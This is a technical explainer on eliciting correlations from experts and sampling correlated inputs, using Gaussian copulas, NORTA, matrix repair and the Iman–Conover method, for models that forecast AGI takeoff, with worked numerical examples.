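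The conversion is approximate because the formula assumes that the expected percentile rises in a straight line. The relationship is curved under the Gaussian copula, which gives inputs the dependence of a multivariate normal distribution whatever their marginals. Under this copula, a mean percentile of 60 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.60, while a median percentile of 60 corresponds to 0.47. The modeller should therefore tell the expert whether to give a mean or a median, and convert the answer using the copula that the simulation will use.

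Whichever question the modeller chooses, the expert should judge only the dependence that the model's equations leave out, to avoid double counting.

### How accurate the answers are

Clemen and Reilly tested the methods in November 1997 on 58 students at Babson College, a business school. The students estimated the correlations between three pairs of monthly financial returns, answering all three types of question for each pair in random order. They had practised on height and weight, and they saw the marginal distribution of each return but no scatterplots. Clemen and Reilly converted the answers to Spearman correlations and compared them with twenty years of data.

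| | S&P 500 and Dow Jones | Chrysler and a car-industry index | Chrysler and Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the data | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Average answer, direct question | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Average answer, concordance | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Average answer, conditional percentile | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Average absolute error, across methods | 0.18–0.22 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.31–0.32 |

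The students put the pairs in the right order on average, but underestimated the two strong correlations. The average absolute error was close to 0.25 for every method. The students found the direct question somewhat easier, rating its difficulty 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.8 for the others. Few were experts, since only 14 had any experience in the securities industry.

Whether an error of 0.25 in a correlation matters depends on the model and on which part of the forecast a reader cares about. Clemen and Reilly tested this on a made-up decision about buying an aircraft, with four nonzero correlations between inputs. They raised or lowered these by 0.25 in every combination. In half of the valid combinations, the standard deviation of profit stayed within 13% of the original, but in the most extreme ones it fell by 43% or rose by 48%. They concluded that people can probably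 judge correlations well enough to be useful.

Tail probabilities are more sensitive to the correlation. In the distance-over-speed example, where the median takeoff is 5 years, moving the correlation from 0.25 to −0.25 raises the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 0.5% to 2.2%. An ordinary error in judging the correlation could therefore double or halve that probability.

Later experiments favoured asking directly for a correlation. *Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two studies. Three of the methods were those in the pilot. The other three, according to the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), used ratings of the strength of the relationship, joint probabilities and conditional probabilities. Asking for a correlation was the most accurate method, its answers varied less, and participants judged it less difficult. Training and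 familiarity with the quantities helped somewhat, as did averaging one person's answers to several types of question.

*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging over more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging over more methods, although each extra expert helped less than the one before. In the Babson results for Chrysler and Eli Lilly, the students were individually wrong by about 0.31, but their average answers were all within 0.08 of the data because many of their errors cancelled. Averaging did not remove the errors they shared, such as their underestimates for the strongly correlated pairs.

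Accuracy can be much worse when the question involves several inputs at once. In *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) tested two ways to elicit conditional rank correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together once others are held fixed. They asked 14 researchers and graduate students about power plant emissions and air pollution in Alabama. In one method, participants estimated how often pollution would exceed its median when emissions from one or more groups of plants exceeded their medians. In the other, they gave one rank correlation directly and then estimated the ratios of other correlations to it.

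The ratio method had an average absolute error of 0.23 on a model fitted to the real data and 0.46 on a second model, in which the researchers had changed the correlations and made one of them negative. The probability method had errors of 0.43 and 0.49. The participants had received large samples of data from both models a week earlier, so lack of information was not the whole problem. They may have relied partly on their sense of how pollution spreads, which was a worse guide to the altered model. The participants who gave the best ranges for single quantities were not reliably the best at judging dependence, which is a reason for caution about correlations from a forecaster known for good marginal forecasts.

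### Questions about an event that happens once

All these experiments used quantities with many observed values, such as monthly returns. AGI will arrive only once, which makes concordance questions awkward. Clemen and Reilly noted this difficulty with a single population of endangered tree frogs. To relate its size to temperature, an expert would have to imagine two separate populations, each with its own climate. Clemen and Reilly suggested that the method might be less useful for one-time events.

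For the equivalent question about AI, an expert would imagine two independent worlds, each with its own AGI training requirement and effective FLOP gap. If the requirement is lower in world A than in world B, what is the probability that the gap is also lower in world A? The population determines how much two men can differ in height and weight, but only the expert's own uncertainty determines how much the two worlds can differ. An expert who imagines worlds with different laws of learning may therefore answer differently from one who imagines the same laws but different algorithms.

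Concordance questions remain useful in fields with many comparable cases. For example, *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance* (Ramousse, Mendoza Lugo and colleagues, 2024) applies them to building management. River flows also provide repeated observations, and *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales Napoles and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert judgements of the dependence between flows in different tributaries.

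Conditional percentiles suit a one-off event better. The modeller can ask a forecaster to suppose that the AGI training requirement is at the 90th percentile of their range, then ask which percentile of their current range for the gap they would expect. The question involves only one world, and forecasters often make updates of this kind.

Forecasters can also estimate how likely two inputs are to fall on the same side of their medians in a single world. *Prior knowledge elicitation* traces this method to work by Fackler in 1991. Under a Gaussian copula, the same-side probability equals the probability of concordance, so τ = 2P − 1 still applies. If a forecaster gives a 65% chance that the requirement and the gap will fall on the same side of their medians, the Kendall correlation is 0.30 and the Spearman correlation is about 0.44.

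Clemen and Reilly recommended combining methods. A modeller could ask a forecaster for a Spearman correlation, plot a sample with that correlation, and calculate the probabilities it implies. If the forecaster finds those probabilities implausible, they can revise the correlation together. This checks only whether the forecaster's beliefs are consistent with one another. Checking their accuracy would require data like the twenty years of stock returns that revealed the Babson students' errors, and most inputs to an AGI model have no such data.

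### Filling in a large matrix

A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, so a model with 30 inputs has 435. At two minutes per pair, one expert would need more than fourteen hours to judge every correlation, and would probably contradict some earlier answers.

Modellers can estimate fewer correlations by grouping inputs. Suppose the 30 inputs fall into five groups, such as spending, hardware, software, training requirements and the economic effects of automation. The modeller then needs one correlation within each group and one for each pair of groups, 15 in total. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also uses grouped correlations. However, all pairs of inputs within a group, or across the same two groups, get the same correlation, even if there is an obvious reason to expect one of the inputs to behave differently.

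Using latent drivers also reduces the number of values to estimate, since even three independent drivers need at most 90 loadings for 30 inputs. Many of these loadings will be zero. For example, the investment climate has no clear effect on the amount of computation that AGI requires.

Clemen and Reilly also mention dependence trees, in which the expert judges only the links that connect the inputs into a tree, so thirty inputs need 29 links. The modeller fills in the other correlations by adding as little structure as possible. For normally distributed inputs, this means multiplying the correlations along the path between two inputs. If the links from A to B and from B to C are both 0.8, then A and C have a correlation of 0.64. This tree can't represent a closer relationship between A and C than their links to B imply.

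### Correlations that cannot all be true

A matrix can be impossible even if every number in it is reasonable. Suppose that inputs A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C. A and C both follow B closely, so they can't be unrelated to each other. Their correlation has to lie in the range

r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(BC)²)] = 0.64 ± 0.36,

that is, between 0.28 and 1.

Suppose the inputs are rescaled so that each has a variance of 1. If the correlation between A and C were zero, the quantity A + C − 1.5B would have a negative variance. The variances of A, C and 1.5B sum to 4.25 (1 + 1 + 2.25), and the covariance terms are −2.4 for A and B and −2.4 for B and C, which gives a total of −0.55. This is impossible because a variance is an average of squares.

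The general rule is that no weighted sum of the inputs may have a negative variance. A matrix that satisfies this rule is called positive semidefinite. Software checks this by calculating the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances of particular weighted sums. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero or higher, no weighted sum has a negative variance. With the A–C correlation at zero, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.13, so the matrix fails. The rule also applies to Spearman correlations, because they are Pearson correlations between ranks.

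Grouped correlations can break the rule too. If two groups of five inputs have correlations of 0.3 within each group and 0.5 between inputs in different groups, the sum of the first group minus the sum of the second would have a variance of −3. Roughly speaking, inputs can't be more closely related to another group than to their own. A matrix built from latent drivers or a tree is always valid, because each method describes a way to generate the inputs.

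Errors in estimating correlations can make the matrix invalid. When Clemen and Reilly shifted the four correlations in their aircraft example by 0.25, five of the 81 resulting matrices were invalid. That model had only four inputs, and a larger matrix has many more weighted sums whose variance could be negative.

A modeller can avoid the problem by calculating the permitted range before each question and showing it to the expert. The ranges narrow as the matrix fills up, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that matter most to the forecast. The modeller can safely combine several experts' matrices by averaging them, as long as each expert's weight is the same for every entry, because an average of valid matrices is valid. Taking the median of each entry separately can produce an invalid matrix.

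### Repairing an invalid matrix

If an invalid matrix covers only a few inputs, it is best to show the expert the contradiction and ask again. This is impractical with hundreds of pairs, so modellers often use software to find the nearest correlation matrix. "Nearest" usually means the valid matrix with the smallest sum of squared changes to the entries. Nicholas Higham published a standard algorithm for this in 2002. It replaces negative eigenvalues with zero, which changes the 1s on the matrix's diagonal. It then resets the diagonal to 1s, which can make an eigenvalue negative again. It repeats these two steps, with a correction each time, until the changes become negligible.

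Shukla, Hasenbein and Kutanoglu (2026), in *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs*, used this kind of repair in a study of flooding and the Texas power grid. They had 16 detailed flood scenarios and wanted 800 more in which 72 variables had similar marginals and correlations. Their sampling method converted each correlation separately to a correlation between normal variables. They note that the converted matrix may be invalid, and that the risk grows with the number of variables, so they replaced it with the closest valid matrix. Someone sampling AI inputs should also check the matrix again after this kind of conversion.

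The nearest valid matrix may not be the most plausible one. The table shows three ways to repair the impossible combination of correlations 0.8, 0.8 and 0.

| | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgements | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Nearest correlation matrix | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.052 |
| All three multiplied by 0.88 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C kept | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.280 |

The nearest valid matrix changes all three correlations, which is reasonable if the modeller was equally unsure of each. But it replaces the zero with a small positive correlation, and modellers often enter a zero because they know of no mechanism that connects the two inputs. Multiplying every correlation by the same factor keeps the zeros, but in a large matrix it also weakens hundreds of correlations that had nothing to do with the contradiction. If the modeller has good evidence for the two values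 of 0.8 and merely guessed the zero, changing only A–C makes more sense. Some programs let the modeller weight each entry so that the repair changes well-supported entries less.

The repaired matrix also has a smallest eigenvalue of exactly zero. In a sample of normal variables with the nearest matrix in the table, B would always equal about 0.69 × (A + C), a dependence nobody intended. Clemen and Reilly warn that even a smallest eigenvalue close to zero can make conditional distributions deceptively narrow. Rounding the correlations to 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05 also makes the matrix invalid again. The modeller can avoid both problems by requiring the smallest eigenvalue to be slightly positive, say 0.01 or more.

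Modellers should publish the matrix from before and after the repair, or at least the largest changes. If a repair moves an important correlation by 0.2, they should look for the conflicting judgements, because otherwise the simulation will use a number that no expert gave.

### Limits set by the marginal distributions

A valid matrix of Pearson correlations may still be unattainable with the marginals the modeller has chosen. For two lognormal inputs, the earlier formula gives its lowest value, −e^(−σ²), when ρ = −1. When the standard deviation σ is 2, a little less than one OOM, the Pearson correlation can't go below about −0.02.

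Positive correlations are also limited when one input is much more uncertain than the other. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the logarithm of a growth rate and 2 for the logarithm of a training requirement. Even if a higher growth rate always came with a higher requirement, the Pearson correlation between the raw values would be only 0.44, because their relationship is too curved for a straight line to fit well.

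These limits don't apply to rank correlations between continuous inputs, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Modellers should therefore normally ask for rank correlations and label the matrix as containing them. Inputs with only a few possible values are an exception. For example, the Spearman correlation between a yes-or-no event with a 15% chance and a continuous input can't exceed about 0.62, because most draws are tied at "no". Modelling one input's distribution conditional on the other avoids this limit.

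## Sampling with a Gaussian copula

Once a modeller has a marginal distribution for every input and a valid correlation matrix, they need to generate draws that match both. A common method starts with correlated normal variables, which are easy to generate, and reshapes each one to fit its marginal. A theorem published by Abe Sklar in 1959 justifies this approach.

### Sklar's theorem

For each input, let Fᵢ(x) be the probability that its value is at most x. Applying Fᵢ to a draw turns the value into a percentile, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the input is continuous, these percentiles are uniformly distributed whatever the marginal looks like. A copula is a joint distribution of such uniform variables. Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution F has a copula C for which

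F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a proper joint distribution. The modeller can therefore choose the marginals and the dependence separately, and later change one without redoing the other. Clemen and Reilly illustrate this with a beta-distributed input, which is confined to a fixed range, and a lognormal input. They plot the joint density at three levels of correlation, with the same two marginals each time.

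The theorem guarantees that the combination is mathematically consistent, but not that it matches the modeller's beliefs. Suppose a shared driver accounts for half the variance of each of two inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. If the modeller then learns the driver's value, each input's standard deviation falls by 29% and the correlation falls to zero. A modeller who narrows the marginals but keeps the old correlation has a valid joint distribution that overstates the remaining dependence.

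With discrete inputs, more than one copula can describe the same joint distribution. If a yes-or-no input has a 15% chance of "yes", its cumulative probability takes only the values 0, 0.85 and 1, and the joint distribution does not determine the copula between those values. The modeller can still sample such an input, but the rank correlation formulas below apply only to continuous inputs.

### The algorithm

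The Gaussian copula is the copula of the multivariate normal distribution. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be standard normal variables with correlation r, and let Φ be the function that turns a standard normal value into its percentile. The joint distribution of Φ(Z₁) and Φ(Z₂) is a Gaussian copula. With more inputs, one correlation for each pair is enough to specify the copula, so the modeller needs only the answers to Clemen and Reilly's questions. However, the Gaussian copula has one particular shape of dependence, which includes a weak link between extreme values.

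The algorithm has five steps.

1. Convert each rank correlation to a correlation r between normal variables. For a Spearman correlation ρ, r = 2 sin(πρ/6). For a Kendall correlation τ, r = sin(πτ/2).
2. Put these values in a matrix R, check that it is positive semidefinite, and factor it. The Cholesky factor of R is a matrix L with zeros above the diagonal for which LLᵀ = R.
3. For each draw, generate one independent standard normal value per input and multiply the list of values by L. The results are normal variables with correlation matrix R.
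4. Apply Φ to each result to get a percentile.
5. Look up that percentile in the input's own marginal distribution. In symbols, xᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(Zᵢ)).

The modeller does the first two steps once and repeats the other three for every draw.

Each row of the Cholesky factor gives the weights for combining the independent values into one of the correlated normal variables. With two inputs, the first variable is ε₁ and the second is rε₁ + √(1 − r²) ε₂, the same formula as drawing the second input conditional on the first. A third input adds a third row. If all three pairs have r = 0.518, the third variable is 0.518ε₁ + 0.292ε₂ + 0.804ε₃. Listing the inputs in a different order changes their weights but not the joint distribution of the draws.

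Standard Cholesky routines stop with an error if the matrix is invalid, and often if its smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. The error can be a useful warning, but some programs silently repair the matrix instead.

### Where the conversion formulas come from

The last two steps apply only increasing functions, so they do not change the order of the draws. The inputs therefore have the same rank correlations as the underlying normal variables, and the modeller only has to find the r that gives two normal variables the right rank correlation.

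Both formulas follow from a standard result about normal variables. If two of them have mean zero and correlation r, the probability that both are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π.

The formula for the Kendall correlation τ comes from comparing two independent draws of the pair (Z₁, Z₂). The difference in Z₁ and the difference in Z₂ are also normal with correlation r. The two draws are in the same order on both variables if these differences have the same sign, which has probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), and solving for r gives the formula in the first step.

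The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the percentiles Φ(Z₁) and Φ(Z₂). Each percentile is the probability that a fresh standard normal value would fall below the one drawn. The average of their product is therefore the probability that two fresh, independent values W₁ and W₂ fall below Z₁ and Z₂ respectively. The differences Z₁ − W₁ and Z₂ − W₂ still have covariance r, but each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is r/2. Putting r/2 into the standard result, subtracting 1/4 for the product of the means and dividing by 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable, gives

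ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2).

Xiao (2016), in *Calculating correlation coefficient for Gaussian copula*, derives the same formula with a longer method that uses series of polynomials. Xiao also shows that for two yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of being yes, a Pearson correlation of ρ requires r = sin(πρ/2). This matches the Kendall formula because the same-side and concordance probabilities are equal.

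### One draw, worked through

The inputs to a takeoff model include the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. In this illustration, the base-10 logarithm of the requirement is normal with mean 36 and standard deviation 3. The gap has a 50% chance of lying between 1 and 4 OOMs and a 50% chance of lying between 4 and 8, and is uniformly distributed within each range. These marginals have the same medians as Davidson's initial guesses, but they are not his distributions.

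Let the Spearman correlation between the two be 0.5. Then r = 2 sin(π/12) = 0.518, and √(1 − r²) = 0.856. Suppose the random number generator returns independent normal values of 1.0 and −0.5. The correlated values are

Z₁ = 1.0

Z₂ = 0.518 × 1.0 + 0.856 × (−0.5) = 0.09.

Their percentiles are 84 and 53.6. For the requirement, the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the mean, so the draw is 10^39 FLOP. For the gap, the 53.6th percentile is 3.6 points into the 50 that the upper range covers, so the draw is 4 + 4 × 3.6/50, or about 4.3 OOMs. The model then runs with AGI requiring 10^39 FLOP and 20% automation requiring about 10^34.7.

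If the inputs had been independent, the second normal value would have stayed at −0.5 (the 31st percentile) and the gap would have been 2.9 OOMs. The correlation widened the gap by 1.4 OOMs because the requirement was high in this draw.

The modeller can use the same calculation to show an expert what a correlation implies. Across all draws, the gap has a median of 4 OOMs and an 80% interval of 1.6 to 7.2. Among draws with a requirement of 10^39, the median is 5.6 and the 80% interval is 2.7 to 7.6. An expert who expects a high requirement to narrow the range much more than this probably has a stronger correlation in mind.

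If the forecaster lowers the median requirement to 10^34 FLOP, only the last step changes. The same random numbers give a requirement of 10^37 FLOP and the same gap of 4.3 OOMs. The Spearman correlation over many draws is still 0.5.

Correlation also makes contradictory draws rarer. The training requirement for 20% automation should be at least roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of the largest run Davidson cited, because AI could not yet automate that much. About 2.2% of draws break this rule when the inputs are independent, because they combine a low requirement with a large gap, compared with about 0.3% when the Spearman correlation is 0.5. The Gaussian copula still allows such combinations, so the modeller needs an equation or a rule for redrawing to exclude them.

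### Which conversion errors matter

The table compares the two conversions.

| Rank correlation | r if it is Spearman | r if it is Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.156 |
| 0.3 | 0.313 | 0.454 |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.717 | 0.891 |
| 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.988 |

A modeller who skips the Spearman conversion and enters ρ directly as r makes only a small error. A target of 0.5 produces draws with a Spearman correlation of 0.483. The shortfall is largest for targets near 0.59, where it is 0.018. This is far smaller than the average error of about 0.25 in the judgements of Clemen and Reilly's students.

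Confusing Spearman and Kendall correlations can change r by up to 0.19, ten times the largest error from skipping the Spearman conversion. Suppose an expert says that two inputs would agree in 75% of comparisons, which is a Kendall correlation of 0.5. If the modeller treats the 0.5 as a Spearman correlation, r is 0.518 instead of 0.707, and the inputs agree in only 67% of comparisons. If the expert instead gives a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and the modeller uses the Kendall formula, the draws have a Spearman correlation of 0.69.

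In the earlier distance-over-speed example, where the median takeoff lasts 5 years, a Spearman correlation of −0.5 between distance and speed gives a 3.3% chance of a takeoff in under a year. Skipping the conversion gives 3.2%, and using the Kendall formula gives 4.1%.

If experts answered different types of question for different pairs of inputs, the modeller should convert each answer with the formula for that type of question before assembling the matrix, so that every entry is a correlation between normal variables.

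Software programs also differ in which correlation the user must enter. In *Simulation of dependent random variables using copulas*, a demonstration script for MATLAB, the user sets a value of 0.7, which the code applies to the normal variables. A user who wants a Spearman correlation of 0.7 would need to enter 0.717. Other programs require the Pearson correlation between the final inputs, which can be a very different number.

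### NORTA: aiming for Pearson correlations

Cario and Nelson introduced NORTA ("normal to anything"), a version of the method for Pearson correlations, in *Modeling and Generating Random Vectors with Arbitrary Marginal Distributions and Correlation Matrix* (1997). It also transforms correlated normal variables, so the draws still have a Gaussian copula. Only the first step differs, because the Pearson correlation between two inputs depends on their marginals as well as on r, and a single conversion formula no longer works for every pair.

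For each pair, the modeller must find the r that gives the transformed variables the target correlation. Calculating the correlation for a given r means averaging the product Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(Zᵢ)) × Fⱼ⁻¹(Φ(Zⱼ)) over the joint normal distribution, which usually requires numerical integration. This correlation never falls as r rises, so a computer can find the right r by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Each pair has its own equation to solve, as *Initialization for NORTA* notes, so 30 inputs require solving 435 equations.

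The computing time is now a minor problem. Xiao expresses the correlation between the inputs as a polynomial in r whose coefficients depend only on the two marginals. Once the coefficients are known, a program can solve the polynomial to find r for any target correlation. In a test with two beta-distributed inputs and six targets, this method took 0.015 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for a search that repeated the integration at each step. The answers agreed to within about 0.001.

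Engineers often call this construction the Nataf transformation. Jakeman, Franzelin and colleagues (2019), in *Polynomial chaos expansions for dependent random variables*, explain that it assumes a Gaussian copula. They used it to generate dependent samples efficiently, but it worked poorly when they used it to make dependent inputs independent before building a fast approximation to a model. This problem matters to a modeller who replaces a slow takeoff simulation with a fast approximation, but not to one who runs the simulation itself on each draw.

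NORTA is useful when the modeller has good reason to match a Pearson correlation, such as one taken from data on quantities with modest spreads. It works poorly for FLOP counts. In the worked example, the largest Pearson correlation that any joint distribution could give the raw training requirement and the gap is less than 10^−10. If the modeller uses the logarithm of the requirement, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 is achievable and needs r = 0.513, close to the Spearman value.

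As Henderson, Chiera and Cooke point out, Clemen and Reilly's method is NORTA with an explicit formula for rank correlations. A modeller with rank correlations can therefore skip the search, but should check that the software allows this. *NORTA demo*, a guide to an R package, describes a procedure that aims for a Pearson correlation matrix. If someone enters a Spearman correlation of 0.5 into such a program for two lognormal inputs whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the program will set r to 0.83 to give the raw values a Pearson correlation of 0.5. Their Spearman correlation will then be 0.82 instead of 0.5.

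For discrete inputs, the search is hard to avoid because ties change the relation between r and the final correlation. In one of Xiao's examples, each of the two inputs is the number of successes in two independent trials with a 20% chance of success. A target correlation of 0.3 requires r = 0.42, and a target of −0.5 requires r = −0.95.

### Why a valid matrix can fail after conversion

In 1975 Li and Hammond suggested a valid matrix that becomes invalid after conversion. It describes three uniform variables, A, B and C, whose Pearson and Spearman correlations are the same. The correlation is −0.4 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.2 between A and C. Given the first two values, the third can be as high as 0.23, so the matrix is valid. The conversion changes the correlations to −0.416, 0.813 and 0.209. With the first two at their new values, the third can't exceed 0.191, so no set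 of normal variables has the required correlations.

Li and Hammond did not prove that three uniform variables with the original correlations exist. Ghosh and Henderson later constructed such variables, as they report in *Properties of the NORTA Method in Higher Dimensions* (2002). The failure is therefore a limitation of the Gaussian copula, since another copula can produce these correlations. It affects Spearman matrices for inputs with any continuous marginals, because the first step uses the same formula for all of them.

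Ghosh and Henderson then measured how often the conversion fails. For each number of variables, they drew 15,000 matrices uniformly at random from the set of all valid correlation matrices and converted each one.

| Number of variables | Invalid after conversion | Share of 15,000 | Average size of the largest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 524 | 3.5% | 0.0057 |
| 5 | 3,271 | 22% | 0.0049 |
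| 7 | 6,988 | 47% | 0.0043 |
| 9 | 10,428 | 70% | 0.0040 |

With seventeen variables, nearly every matrix failed. This is because the matrices that fail tend to lie near the boundary of the valid set, and in a space with many dimensions almost all the volume is near the boundary. In a three-dimensional cube, for example, 73% of the volume is more than a twentieth of the width from every face. Seventeen variables have 136 correlations, and in a 136-dimensional cube that share is less than one in a million.

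The last column of the table shows that the matrices that failed needed only small changes to become valid. Ghosh and Henderson used an optimisation program to find a valid matrix while keeping the largest change to any entry as small as possible. That change averaged about 0.005. When they minimised the sum of the changes instead, the largest change grew with the number of variables, so the first approach is safer for a modeller who doesn't want any single correlation to change much.

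The failure rates are a poor guide to the risk for a typical AI model. A matrix picked at random from all valid matrices is usually close to being invalid, whereas modellers tend to enter moderate correlations and many zeros. If 30 inputs all have Spearman correlations of 0.3 with one another, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.70 before conversion and 0.69 after it, so the matrix is far from failing. The conversion changes each entry by at most about 0.018, so for n inputs it can lower the smallest eigenvalue by at most about 0.018 × (n − 1). A matrix of ten inputs with a smallest eigenvalue above 0.17 will therefore always stay valid, and many with lower values will too.

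A matrix that the modeller has repaired is much more likely to become invalid after conversion, because the repair leaves it on the boundary of the set of valid matrices. The nearest valid matrix to the earlier impossible example has correlations of 0.725, 0.725 and 0.052. If these are Spearman correlations, conversion changes them to 0.741, 0.741 and 0.054. With the first two at 0.741, the third would have to be at least 0.098, so the matrix is invalid again.

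Converting first and repairing afterwards is therefore better, because the converted matrix goes into the Cholesky step and has to be valid there. The modeller can then convert each entry of the repaired matrix back with ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2) to find the Spearman correlations that the draws will have, apart from random variation.

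## Reordering samples by rank: the Iman–Conover method

A modeller can also draw every input separately and then change only which values appear together. Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover developed this approach for a study of radioactive waste buried in salt. Their model's inputs included the properties of nearby rock and the time before groundwater reaches the waste, and they expected these to be correlated. They described an early version of the method in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980) and published the standard version in 1982.

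### The algorithm

Suppose the modeller wants n draws.

1. Draw n values of each input from its own distribution, ignoring the other inputs.
2. Replace each value with a score that depends only on its rank. The value with rank i gets the score Φ⁻¹(i/(n + 1)), which is the standard normal value at that percentile. Statisticians call these van der Waerden scores, or normal scores.
3. Calculate the correlation matrix of the scores and find its Cholesky factor Q. Multiplying each row of scores by the inverse of Q removes any correlation that arose by chance.
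4. Find the Cholesky factor P of the target correlation matrix and multiply each row by P. The scores now have exactly the target correlations.
5. Rearrange each input's values to match the order of its new scores. The smallest value goes in the row with the smallest score, the next smallest in the row with the next score, and so on.

The modeller then discards the scores and runs the model on each row.

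In their 1980 version, Iman and Conover shuffled each column of scores at random. A modeller who dislikes the resulting correlations can shuffle again and keep the best attempt. *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (Wicklin, 2021) instead takes the order of the scores from the drawn values, so the same values and target correlations always produce the same pairing.

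### Six draws, worked through

The table shows the method applied to six draws of the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, with a target correlation of 0.5. The values are illustrative, and the rows are sorted by the training requirement.

| Draw | Requirement (FLOP) | Gap as drawn (OOMs) | Requirement score | Gap score | Gap score after step 3 | Gap score after step 4 | Gap after reordering (OOMs) |
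|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^31 | 5.5 | −1.07 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.27 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 10^33 | 2.2 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.73 | −0.92 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10^35 | 7.2 | −0.18 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 10^37 | 1.4 | 0.18 | −1.07 | −1.06 | −0.82 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10^38 | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 10^41 | 3.1 | 1.07 | −0.18 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 5.5 |

The two original columns of scores have a correlation of −0.254, purely by chance. Step 3 removes it by setting

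uncorrelated gap score = (gap score + 0.254 × requirement score) / √(1 − 0.254²).

Step 4 then mixes in the requirement score:

correlated gap score = 0.5 × requirement score + 0.866 × uncorrelated gap score.

For the first draw this is 0.5 × (−1.07) + 0.866 × 0.30 = −0.27, the third-lowest result in its column, so that draw gets the third-smallest gap, 3.1 OOMs. Neither step changes the requirement's scores, so its values stay where they were.

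When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation can be calculated from the difference d between the two ranks in each row:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

With six draws, the rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between paired ranks. The gaps as drawn have ranks 5, 2, 6, 1, 4 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 44 and the correlation is −0.26. After reordering, the ranks are 3, 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5, so the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 0.43.

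The result misses the target because step 4 gives the scores a Pearson correlation of exactly 0.5, but step 5 uses only their order. With six draws, the closest possible Spearman correlation to 0.5 is 0.49, and the method did not produce it.

### Why the scores are normal

Iman and Conover's 1980 version used the plain ranks 1 to n as scores. This makes the algorithm slightly simpler but produces an odd joint distribution. According to Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices*, plain ranks give scatterplots pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends, while normal scores give ellipses.

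Plain ranks are evenly spaced from 1 to n, so a mixture of two ranks has sharp limits. In a large sample with a target correlation of 0.5, the draw with the lowest training requirement cannot have a gap above about the 71st percentile. A forecaster who thinks a low requirement makes a large gap unlikely probably doesn't mean that it makes one impossible. Normal scores have no such cutoff, and with many draws they give the inputs nearly the same dependence as a Gaussian copula.

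The choice of scores affects the joint distribution even when the correlation stays the same. *The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the manual for the Python library aggregate, compares normal, uniform and exponential scores using 1,000 pairs of values. The marginals are identical and all three correlations are about 0.64, but the scatterplots look quite different, and the sum of the two variables has a more sharply peaked distribution with exponential scores than with normal ones.

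### How close the match is

Iman and Conover tested their 1980 version by running it 100 times at each of four sample sizes. The table shows the results for two of their targets.

| Draws per sample | Average correlation, target 0.75 | Standard deviation | Average correlation, target −0.95 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.724 | 0.062 | −0.923 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.729 | 0.035 | −0.934 | 0.018 |
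| 50 | 0.741 | 0.020 | −0.942 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.743 | 0.009 | −0.946 | 0.005 |

The average correlations are all slightly too weak. The shortfall is too consistent to be chance, but it falls below 0.01 by 100 draws, which is trivial compared with the errors people make when judging correlations. In the waste model, which had 15 correlated inputs and 100 draws, the largest error among the 105 correlations was 0.036.

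The method also helps when the target correlation is zero. With 100 draws, the correlations that Iman and Conover set to zero had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, whereas ordinary independent draws would give about 0.10. A modeller who wants some inputs to be independent can therefore include them in the matrix with zeros to prevent accidental correlations in a small sample.

Normal scores also introduce a small error, because the Spearman correlation of normal variables is slightly weaker than their Pearson correlation. In Wicklin's example with 100 draws, targets of 0.75 and −0.70 produced Spearman correlations of 0.73 and −0.65. The formula for normal variables gives 0.734 and −0.683, which accounts for all of the first error and about a third of the second. The modeller can remove this part of the error by converting the target Spearman correlations to Pearson correlations before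 step 4, as in copula sampling.

In the Iman–Conover method, only the scores have exactly the target correlations. The rank correlations of the reordered values can differ from the target, although the manual for the `aggregate` package says they match exactly. In the manual's own example, with 20 draws and a target of 0.80, the Spearman correlation works out to 0.79.

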